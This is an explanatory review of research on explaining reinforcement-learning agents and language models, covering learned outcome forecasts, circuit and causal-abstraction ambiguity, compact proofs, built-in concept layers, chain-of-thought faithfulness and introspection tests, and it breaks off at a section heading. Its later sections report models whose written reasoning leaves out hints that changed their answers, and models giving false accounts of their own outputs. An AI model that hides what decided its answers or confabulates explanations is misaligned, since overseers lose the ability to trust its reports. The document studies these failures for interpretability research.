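*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn forecasts for a finished policy without building a transition model. The user chooses an outcome, such as a reward or an event. The explainer estimates the outcome's average at each future step, assuming the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, this average is its probability. For example, if the seasoned robot goes east from the start, it has no chance of reaching the charger on its first move and a 50% chance on its second.

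The explainer learns these forecasts through running totals. Let Fₕ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of the outcome over the first h moves, with F₀ = 0. After seeing a move from s to s′ with outcome o, the explainer makes the update

Fₕ(s, a) ← Fₕ(s, a) + α [o + γ Fₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Fₕ(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the finished policy would take in s′. The observed move can come from any other policy, so the explainer can also learn about actions that the agent never takes. Subtracting one total from the next gives the forecast for a single move:

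outcome on move h = (Fₕ − Fₕ₋₁) / γʰ⁻¹

For the robot and the charger, F₁ is 0 and F₂ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The forecast for the second move is therefore 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

An explainer can learn the separate forecasts directly from another policy's moves. The forecast for move h equals the average forecast for move h − 1 as seen from the next state, so the explainer can learn each forecast from the previous one. Ruggeri and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that this is impossible and that the totals are necessary. If all the estimates start at zero and share the same step size, this method and the one that uses totals give identical numbers.

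They also prove that totals stored in a table each approach their true values under two conditions. The data must include every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must never rise, and must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets the second condition, but a constant one doesn't. The proof starts with the shortest horizon and works upwards, because the total for h moves depends only on the total for h − 1. An earlier proof needed an extra condition on the discount factor, which Ruggeri and colleagues removed.

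An explainer has to stop after some number of steps, H. If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, the part of the value that it leaves out is at most

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps, the amount left out is at most about 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same 50 steps could leave out as much as 60, and lowering the limit to 0.05 would take 757 steps. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the rewards. But if every run ends within H steps, nothing is left out.

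### How wrong a single forecast can be

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a version of Taxi with a fuel tank and traffic. Each attempt to move uses a unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing, and the agent loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel. They trained a nearly optimal agent and then trained the explainer to forecast six events.

In one example, the forecasts show how a small difference in fuel changes the agent's route. With 10 units, the taxi will probably collect the passenger after four or five steps and drop him off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and drop him off after 23 to 29 steps. The single most probable path, which van der Waa and colleagues use, would leave out the chance that a taxi with 10 units gets stuck early and turns back for fuel.

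To measure accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the true probabilities from the environment's rules and compared them with the forecasts for every state reached in 10,000 runs. The typical (root-mean-square) error was at most about 0.024. The largest errors, averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment, were much bigger:

| Event | Largest error, agent's own action | Largest error, other actions |
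|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that their explanations are reliable and trustworthy. That is fair for most of the forecasts, but a user who asks why the taxi didn't take another route could get a probability that is off by 0.78, with no warning. Most of the errors were underestimates. The totals start at zero, and an estimate that is still too low makes the estimates for longer horizons too low as well.

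A learned transition model has a similar problem. If it predicts the next state correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts every step of a 50-step run correctly only about 36% of the time. But simulation does produce whole runs, whereas separate forecasts for each step, like a belief map, can't show which events belong to the same run.

Some agents already make their own forecasts. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) studies agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One of them, MuZero, searches through possible futures before each move. A separate network that saw only the current position and action predicted all five of MuZero's next actions correctly in 40% of cases. When the network also saw the line of play that MuZero had examined most, this rose to 87%.

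Chung and colleagues also ran agents forward in a learned model of the game. When they made the models less accurate, predictions of actions based on an agent's plans held up better than those based on simulation, though the results for predicting events were mixed. These scores measure how well a method predicts what the agent does. MuZero searches again before every move and may change its plan, so a plan can correctly describe what MuZero expected even if it later does something else.

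The same gap affects tests with human users. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing whether people who read an explanation can predict the agent's next action or pick its goal from a list. Someone who read that the lucky robot "expects the charger on half of its trips" would correctly predict that it goes east, so this false account would pass the action test. The goal test is stricter because the researchers train the agents themselves and know each one's goal.

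### Retraining the agent to list its rewards

Towers and colleagues change the agent itself. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces each action value with a list of the discounted rewards that the agent expects on its next few moves. For the drone that chooses between a treasure and a row of coins, the lists are:

| Route | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
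| Up, to the treasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down, along the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The list has N entries for the next N rewards and one more for all rewards after them. In training, the target for the first entry is the reward just received. The target for each later entry is the previous entry in the next state's list, multiplied by the discount factor. The last entry's target also includes the discounted estimate of all rewards after that. The agent adds up the list for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

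Towers and colleagues first tried training the network only on the totals, but it did not learn the correct lists. This is expected, because a list with 0.652 in all five places also adds up to 3.26, so training on totals does not favour either list.

Instead of starting from scratch, they retrained existing agents for three Atari games. The new agent, or student, learned from the original agent's replay buffer for a million steps and then played the game for another four million. Throughout, an extra term in the training pulled its choices towards the original's. In one training run per game with N = 25, the students scored slightly higher than the originals:

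| Game | Original | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

This is good evidence that adding the lists doesn't harm performance. It also shows that the student is a different agent, at least in Ms Pacman, where it scored 13% more.

Towers and colleagues found that the students' total values came close to the originals' values. But they also argue that the total doesn't determine the list, so the close match doesn't show that the original expected the same rewards at the same times. They judged the lists by what they knew of the games. In Space Invaders, for example, the student expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often a player can shoot an alien. A stronger test would compare the lists with the rewards the student went on to collect.

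Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose forward simulation for *TalkToAgent*, a system that answers questions about agents in plain language. They rejected the methods of Towers and of Ruggeri because, they said, both require retraining the agent. Towers's method does, but Ruggeri and colleagues train only a separate explainer and leave the agent unchanged. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, TalkToAgent picked the right explanation tool for 96.7% of questions, but that figure doesn't measure whether the forecasts were correct.

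### What each account is true of

The lucky robot shows how much depends on the data. These are the chances of reaching the charger that each method would give for going east from the start, if it had enough data and worked perfectly:

| Method | Chance of reaching the charger | What this is true of |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on the real ramp | 50% | The robot's policy |
| Ruggeri and colleagues' method, using new trips | 50% | The robot's policy |
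| Either method, using only the robot's training record | 100% | The robot's expectation |
| Retraining on the real ramp | 50% | The retrained robot's expectation |

Towers and colleagues' method lists only rewards, so the last row assumes that the explainer knows the charger is worth 10. If the lucky robot's student first trained on the lucky record, its list for going east would be 0 and then 9. Practice on the real ramp would change the 9 to 4.5. The student would still go east, so nobody could tell from its behaviour that its expectations now differed from the original robot's.

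This hardly matters to a developer who can replace the original with the student. The student chooses its actions by adding up the list, so the list describes the numbers it acts on. But an investigator who wants to know why the original robot drove into the ditch can't rely on the student's list.

The Taxi experiment can't show whether Ruggeri and colleagues' method recovers an agent's expectations. Their agent was nearly optimal and the explainer learned about the same environment, so the policy's actual outcomes were probably almost the same as those the agent had learned to expect. A simulation can be treated as a good account of an agent's expectations if the agent is known to have had long and representative training in the environment where it now works. But the finished agent doesn't provide that information about its training.

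According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the information needed to explain intended outcomes "must be collected in conjunction with training the agent". This is too strong if the goal is to know what will happen, because simulation and learned forecasts can predict this without any record from training. Explaining what the agent expected does require a record, but it doesn't have to be a belief map. If the developers save the starting values, the step sizes and all the moves in the order the agent learned from them, anyone can repeat the updates later and obtain exactly the map that would have formed during training. In Taxi, a log of a million moves takes about four million numbers (a state, an action, a reward and a next state for each), compared with nine million for the full set of maps.

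## Does reading a network's internals settle which account is right?

An explainer without a training log may still have the agent's weights. The weights can't distinguish the two learners, but they determine every step of the agent's calculation, so one might expect them to settle any dispute about its mechanism.

In one sense, a network's internals do settle which account is right, because a list of every multiplication and addition is an exact account. But most people want a simpler account, such as "it detects water on the ramp, then turns back". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a simpler algorithm that the network runs, and to find where in the network each step happens.

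This explainer can always tell apart networks with different weights, so the two-agents argument does not apply to it. But many accounts of a single network may pass the tests that researchers use.

### Swapping activations

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons, and the number a neuron outputs is its activation. Suppose a small network computes XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 ("either") and whether both are ("both"), and outputs 1 if "either" is true and "both" is false. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if one of these is true. The two algorithms always give the same output, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour which one it runs.

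Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network's activations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of neurons holds the value of "either". She runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1 and records the group's activations. She then runs it on 0 and 0, but overwrites the group's activations with the recorded ones. In the first algorithm, "either" would now be true and "both" would still be false, so the output should be 1, even though the network normally outputs 0 for each pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

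Other researchers start from the network. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else, and then try to interpret its neurons.

### Thousands of accounts of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether more than one account can pass these tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that it was small enough for a computer to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or over 45,000 accounts in total. They also tried to match two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons and found 159 matches that scored perfectly on the swaps, including some for each algorithm.

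Larger networks had more accounts. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of accounts, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

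They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network also has at least 3,209.

Some of this variety comes from the terms the accounts are allowed to use. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron computes "either", but if only activations above 1.5 count, it computes "both". Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates as interpretations, so these two could appear as rival accounts, even though "it adds the inputs" describes the neuron better.

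Redundancy also adds to the variety of circuits. If two neurons do the same job, the network may still work without one of them, and a circuit containing only one of the two can compute XOR perfectly. Each circuit is then enough to compute XOR, but the full network does not use one circuit to the exclusion of the other. Circuit error measures what part of a network can do alone, while a mechanism claim is about what that part does within the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests could require researchers to justify, by intervention, whatever their account leaves out.

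### Is one right account necessary?

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation must be unique. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network could accept any account that does this well. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. If uniqueness does matter, Méloux and colleagues think that current tests are insufficient and that choosing the simplest account won't solve the problem. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different account because it involves one more neuron.

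The practical view works as long as the rival accounts have the same implications for what the user plans to do. But a developer who wants to remove a habit from an agent has to choose which neurons to change, and if two accounts place the same step in different neurons, her choice would depend on which account she used.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but several papers from 2026 suggest that the problem doesn't disappear with size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the number of connections (50 connections have about 10¹⁵ subsets) that some very different circuits must produce almost the same final numbers. If the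 model prefers its answer by a clear margin, those circuits also give the same answer.

The ambiguity is worse in some cases than in others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher would report as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

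What a circuit reveals about a task also depends on its level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, so they revealed little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent within it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may handle different examples of one task by different mechanisms, which could explain the inconsistency. If so, a circuit that reproduces all the answers may combine several mechanisms, and an account that describes only one would be wrong.

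### When any algorithm fits any network

In a real network, a step of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one or more of them, and translate back. This translation, called an alignment map, must be reversible. It is often linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. A computer searches for the map that makes the most swaps succeed.

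Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be as complex as you like, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
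- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They show, for example, that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet the second condition with probability one if their weights are random and the numbers are not rounded. The third condition can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

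The XOR network shows roughly how this can happen. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so a complex enough map can identify the input and give it any labels, such as "either is true". Swapping one label between two runs can create a combination that no real input has. Whoever builds the map can assign this combination to unused activations that the rest of the network turns into the required output. By doing this for every swap, they can make the network match "either and not both", "only the first or only the second" or any other algorithm for XOR. A perfect score then shows only that the network gives the right outputs, because the map is carrying out the algorithm's steps.

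The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Only the two largest models learned the task, but complex maps perfectly matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with random weights.

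In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. This suggests that linear maps are better at detecting what the model itself does, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify that intuition formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have supplied part of the solution.

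One check did expose the complex maps, which scored low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in their training. A researcher can therefore require a map to score well on new kinds of input as well as familiar ones. The theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it proves only that a perfect map exists, not that a computer could learn one that works on unfamiliar inputs.

A high score therefore supports an algorithm only if we already have reason to believe that the network stores information the way the map assumes. If the network stores a step non-linearly, a linear map may miss the true algorithm. But a map powerful enough to find it may also fit false ones, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

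### False matches with simple maps

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove all false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can connect two unrelated parts of a network. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman. Another, n, controls the verb, and the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Every sentence has a singular subject, so n is always −1. Now define two new coordinates:

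u = g and w = n − g

In a sentence about a man, u is −1 and w is 0. If we replace u with the +1 from a sentence about a woman and translate back, n becomes w + u = 1 and the model writes "are". Without this intervention, the model never uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. It only appears to do so here because the map reads the gender from one place and writes it to another.

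Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on a billion-parameter Pythia model and got strong effects for this deliberately absurd rule. They proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, a narrower class of linear maps.

Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time, possibly by first working out whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect, but slightly more flexible linear maps could. Yet when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model was still right 98.8% of the time, so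 it hardly needed them. They note that models can compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

They also compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the answer. The two were at right angles in the addition case, but could line up for a rule the model really follows, that plural subjects take plural verbs. Researchers can use both checks to catch false matches that pass the swap test. But the definition of a false match depends on whether the two directions operate independently in the model, and Sutter and colleagues have no exact definition of independence.

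This bears on an older dispute about swap tests, which Méloux and colleagues describe. Critics argued that a swap may activate a normally dormant pathway, and defenders replied that the resulting account is still useful for prediction and control. The account of carrying correctly predicts what happens after a swap, but it gives the wrong prediction for a deletion.

### Inputs that are enough to fix the output

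A proof can establish a narrower claim about a network without identifying its algorithm. A set of input features is sufficient for an output if the output stays the same whatever the other features are. Suppose a robot with ten on-off sensors goes east when one shows a low battery and another shows a ramp ahead. An explainer can try all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the other eight sensors. If the robot goes east every time, this proves that the two readings are sufficient.

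Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. If an image has 784 black or white pixels and an explanation fixes 100 of them, more than 10²⁰⁵ images remain. A program can save time by calculating the range of activations that a whole group of inputs could produce. But no known method is fast for every network, because a network can compute any logical formula. If a formula is false for one setting of its variables, the empty set of features is sufficient for the output "false" only if the formula is false for every other setting too. Checking this is a standard problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Finding the smallest sufficient set may also require many such checks.

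An action can have more than one sufficient set. If the robot goes east whenever a floor sensor or a wall sensor detects the ramp, and both detect it, either reading alone is sufficient. An explanation that cites the floor sensor doesn't conflict with one that cites the wall sensor, because neither is meant as a complete list of what the network uses. They also don't show what the network does with the reading.

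### Better understanding, shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used accounts of a network's mechanism to prove how often it is right. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

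The models used a fairly simple method. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention, that determines how much the item affects the output. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied the number with the most attention to the output. For the input 5, 20, 19, 3, the 20 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 19, so the model outputs 20.

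Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation C on the weights of a particular model M. The theorem guarantees that, for every model of this type,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

The guarantee holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the model, because the calculation assumes the worst about any part they haven't explained. A poor account only lowers the accuracy that can be guaranteed.

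The longest proof tries every input and needs no understanding of the model. A shorter one uses the structure of the attention calculation. If the model is right on every list made only from the largest number, the last number and one other number in the input, it must be right on the full input. So the proof only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. The shortest proofs also use the account of how attention grows with the size of a number.

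| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show that making better use of what is known about the model can double the guarantee with almost no extra calculation. Gross and colleagues also compared different models using the same type of proof. These proofs treat the attention calculation as depending only on the size of each number, and the guarantees tended to be higher for models in which this was closer to the truth.

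Researchers can use these proofs to compare accounts without relying on an alignment map. But the proofs don't show that the model runs the algorithm in the account, or that no other account would do as well. The proof by checking every input gives the highest guarantee but contains no account of the mechanism.

Small errors add up, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The errors mostly cancel in practice, but there may be no short explanation of why. The models in the table have one layer and only about 8,300 weights, roughly a millionth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

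### Building the explanation into the model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing in advance the variables the explanation will use and training the model to use them, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Unlike a belief map, these variables help to produce the output. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not push a model to form the neat variables that explainers look for afterwards.

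Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and a layer of concepts just before the output. A language model gives a score to each word, or part of a word, that it might produce. In Steerling-8B, that score is a sum:

score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 4.5, with 3 coming from "football", 1 from "informal tone" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing the football concept from this layer will lower the score by exactly 3. The network adds up these contributions whenever it produces a word, so nobody has to search for a map between the concepts and the network.

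Madsen and colleagues also trained the model on texts with words masked out, so an explainer can remove a word and measure the effect without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen. The model can also find training texts that it represents similarly to its output, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those texts caused the output.

The concepts need labels, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable library, so they built one with over 33,000 concepts and used it to label about 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). When they checked label quality, they passed any label that scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, which they acknowledge is a permissive standard. They tested in a separate study whether people recognise the concepts.

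The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. A better test compared models with and without concepts, trained with equal computing power, over a thousandfold range. Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale, and that larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the model's own developers.

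The exact sum doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what the concept contained. The remainder can also absorb much of the prediction, so they train the model to keep the remainder small and report its size.

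The sum also doesn't explain how the model arrived at its concepts. The layers before the concept layer form an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make every neuron understandable. To explain why the model treated a passage as being about football, an explainer has to look for an algorithm in those layers, and many accounts may again pass the same tests.

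## Can a language-model agent be relied on to explain itself?

An agent built on a language model can serve as its own post-hoc explainer, since one can ask it in plain language why, for example, it treated a passage as being about football. Its answer will usually sound plausible because the model has learned from a lot of text in which people give reasons. Whether the answer is correct depends on what kind of account it is.

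### Reasoning, explanations and reports

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this reasoning faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written text and not through a shortcut, which makes written reasoning a mechanism claim. Suppose a model steers the ramp robot and writes, "The battery is low and the charger is close, so go east." If the robot would have gone east whatever the model had written, the text played no part in the decision.

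A user can also ask for an explanation after the agent acts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This standard tests claims about behaviour, so an explanation could meet it and still be wrong about what the agent expects, just as someone with a false account of the lucky robot can correctly predict that it goes east.

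Finally, a model can report on its internal states, for example by naming the concept it is processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for such a report to show introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
- That dependence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written, which anyone could read.
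- The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just produce a word that the state makes likely.

A model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate, but it fails the second condition if the model is only repeating what it learned in training.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Even after reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often,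 its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

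These higher figures don't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test. Young suggests it scored higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed.

The results also depend heavily on the scoring method. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure immediately passed any text with a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor without making clear that his opinion had decided the answer.

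A model that usually acknowledges one kind of hint won't necessarily acknowledge another. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. The tests also used single questions with four options, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions that affect what it sees next.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the instruction to select exactly one answer could also explain the difference. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

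### Is an omission an error?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. They tested three small models, whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time, and replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

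Both sides can be right about the same text. A hint that a professor prefers B may lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument may then lead it to answer B. The information flows through the reasoning, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires. But someone reading the reasoning would not learn that the model would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times, and measured the chance that at least one of the texts mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model after 16 texts. They take the rise as evidence that the reasoning was merely incomplete. However, if each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance after 16 texts would still be about 89%, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A user who reads one text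 would then miss the hint 87% of the time. For the two other kinds of hint they tried, extra texts made little difference.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey tested a model's reports on its internal states by planting the states himself. He recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this difference to the model's activations later pushes the model towards that concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, and then named the right concept.

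Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when a thought was injected at the best layer and strength. When nothing was injected, neither it nor the other released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. This is good evidence that some of its reports depend on its internal states, although it missed most of the injected thoughts. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented other details in its replies, such as how the thought felt.

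Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its actions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply in a context where the word made no sense, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This explanation depended on an internal state, as introspection requires, but it was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. So a model can draw on its internal states and still be wrong about why it produced an output.

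### What the replications found

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9% of cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

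Injection can also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests small models with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and attributes their apparent detections of injected thoughts to this bias. The bias doesn't fully explain the results for Qwen3-235B. At one setting, injection led Qwen to say in 29% of its replies that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported injected thoughts more often.

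Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the models detect tampering with their activations specifically. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They couldn't reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations, even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which might have done better.

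Some planted states are also very easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The released base version of OLMo 3 32B was right in 89.6% of trials, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But early in the model's training, when its answers were still no better than guesses, a simple classifier trained on the activations could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time. The classifier also beat chance on a network with random weights. A model that can report such an easily detected disturbance may still be unable to report which of several considerations decided its answer.

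### Training models to describe themselves

If models are poor at describing their own computations, training might improve them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. They asked what kinds of input activate a given internal feature, what would happen if someone swapped an activation, and whether the answer would change without part of the input. Existing interpretability methods supplied the answers for training. These are the scores, out of 100, for describing features that were not in the training data:

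| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without this training | 40.1 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score. Li and colleagues also argue that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama. But its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did equally well. Li and colleagues report that an explainer does better the more it resembles its target, so the advantage may come from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model.

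The trained model also inherits the limits of the methods that produced its training explanations. If several accounts of a mechanism pass the same tests, the model learns whichever one the method produced. Questions about the effect of removing an input are safer, because anyone can remove the input and check the answer.

A model's report can also be correct without being based on the signal it describes. Suppose two internal signals, one for risk and one for urgency, always rise together. The model could report the risk correctly using only the urgency signal. To tell which signal the report depends on, researchers have to change one without the other. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses such changes during training, which makes the reports depend less on signals that are merely correlated with the right one.

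### Models with known rules and false explanations

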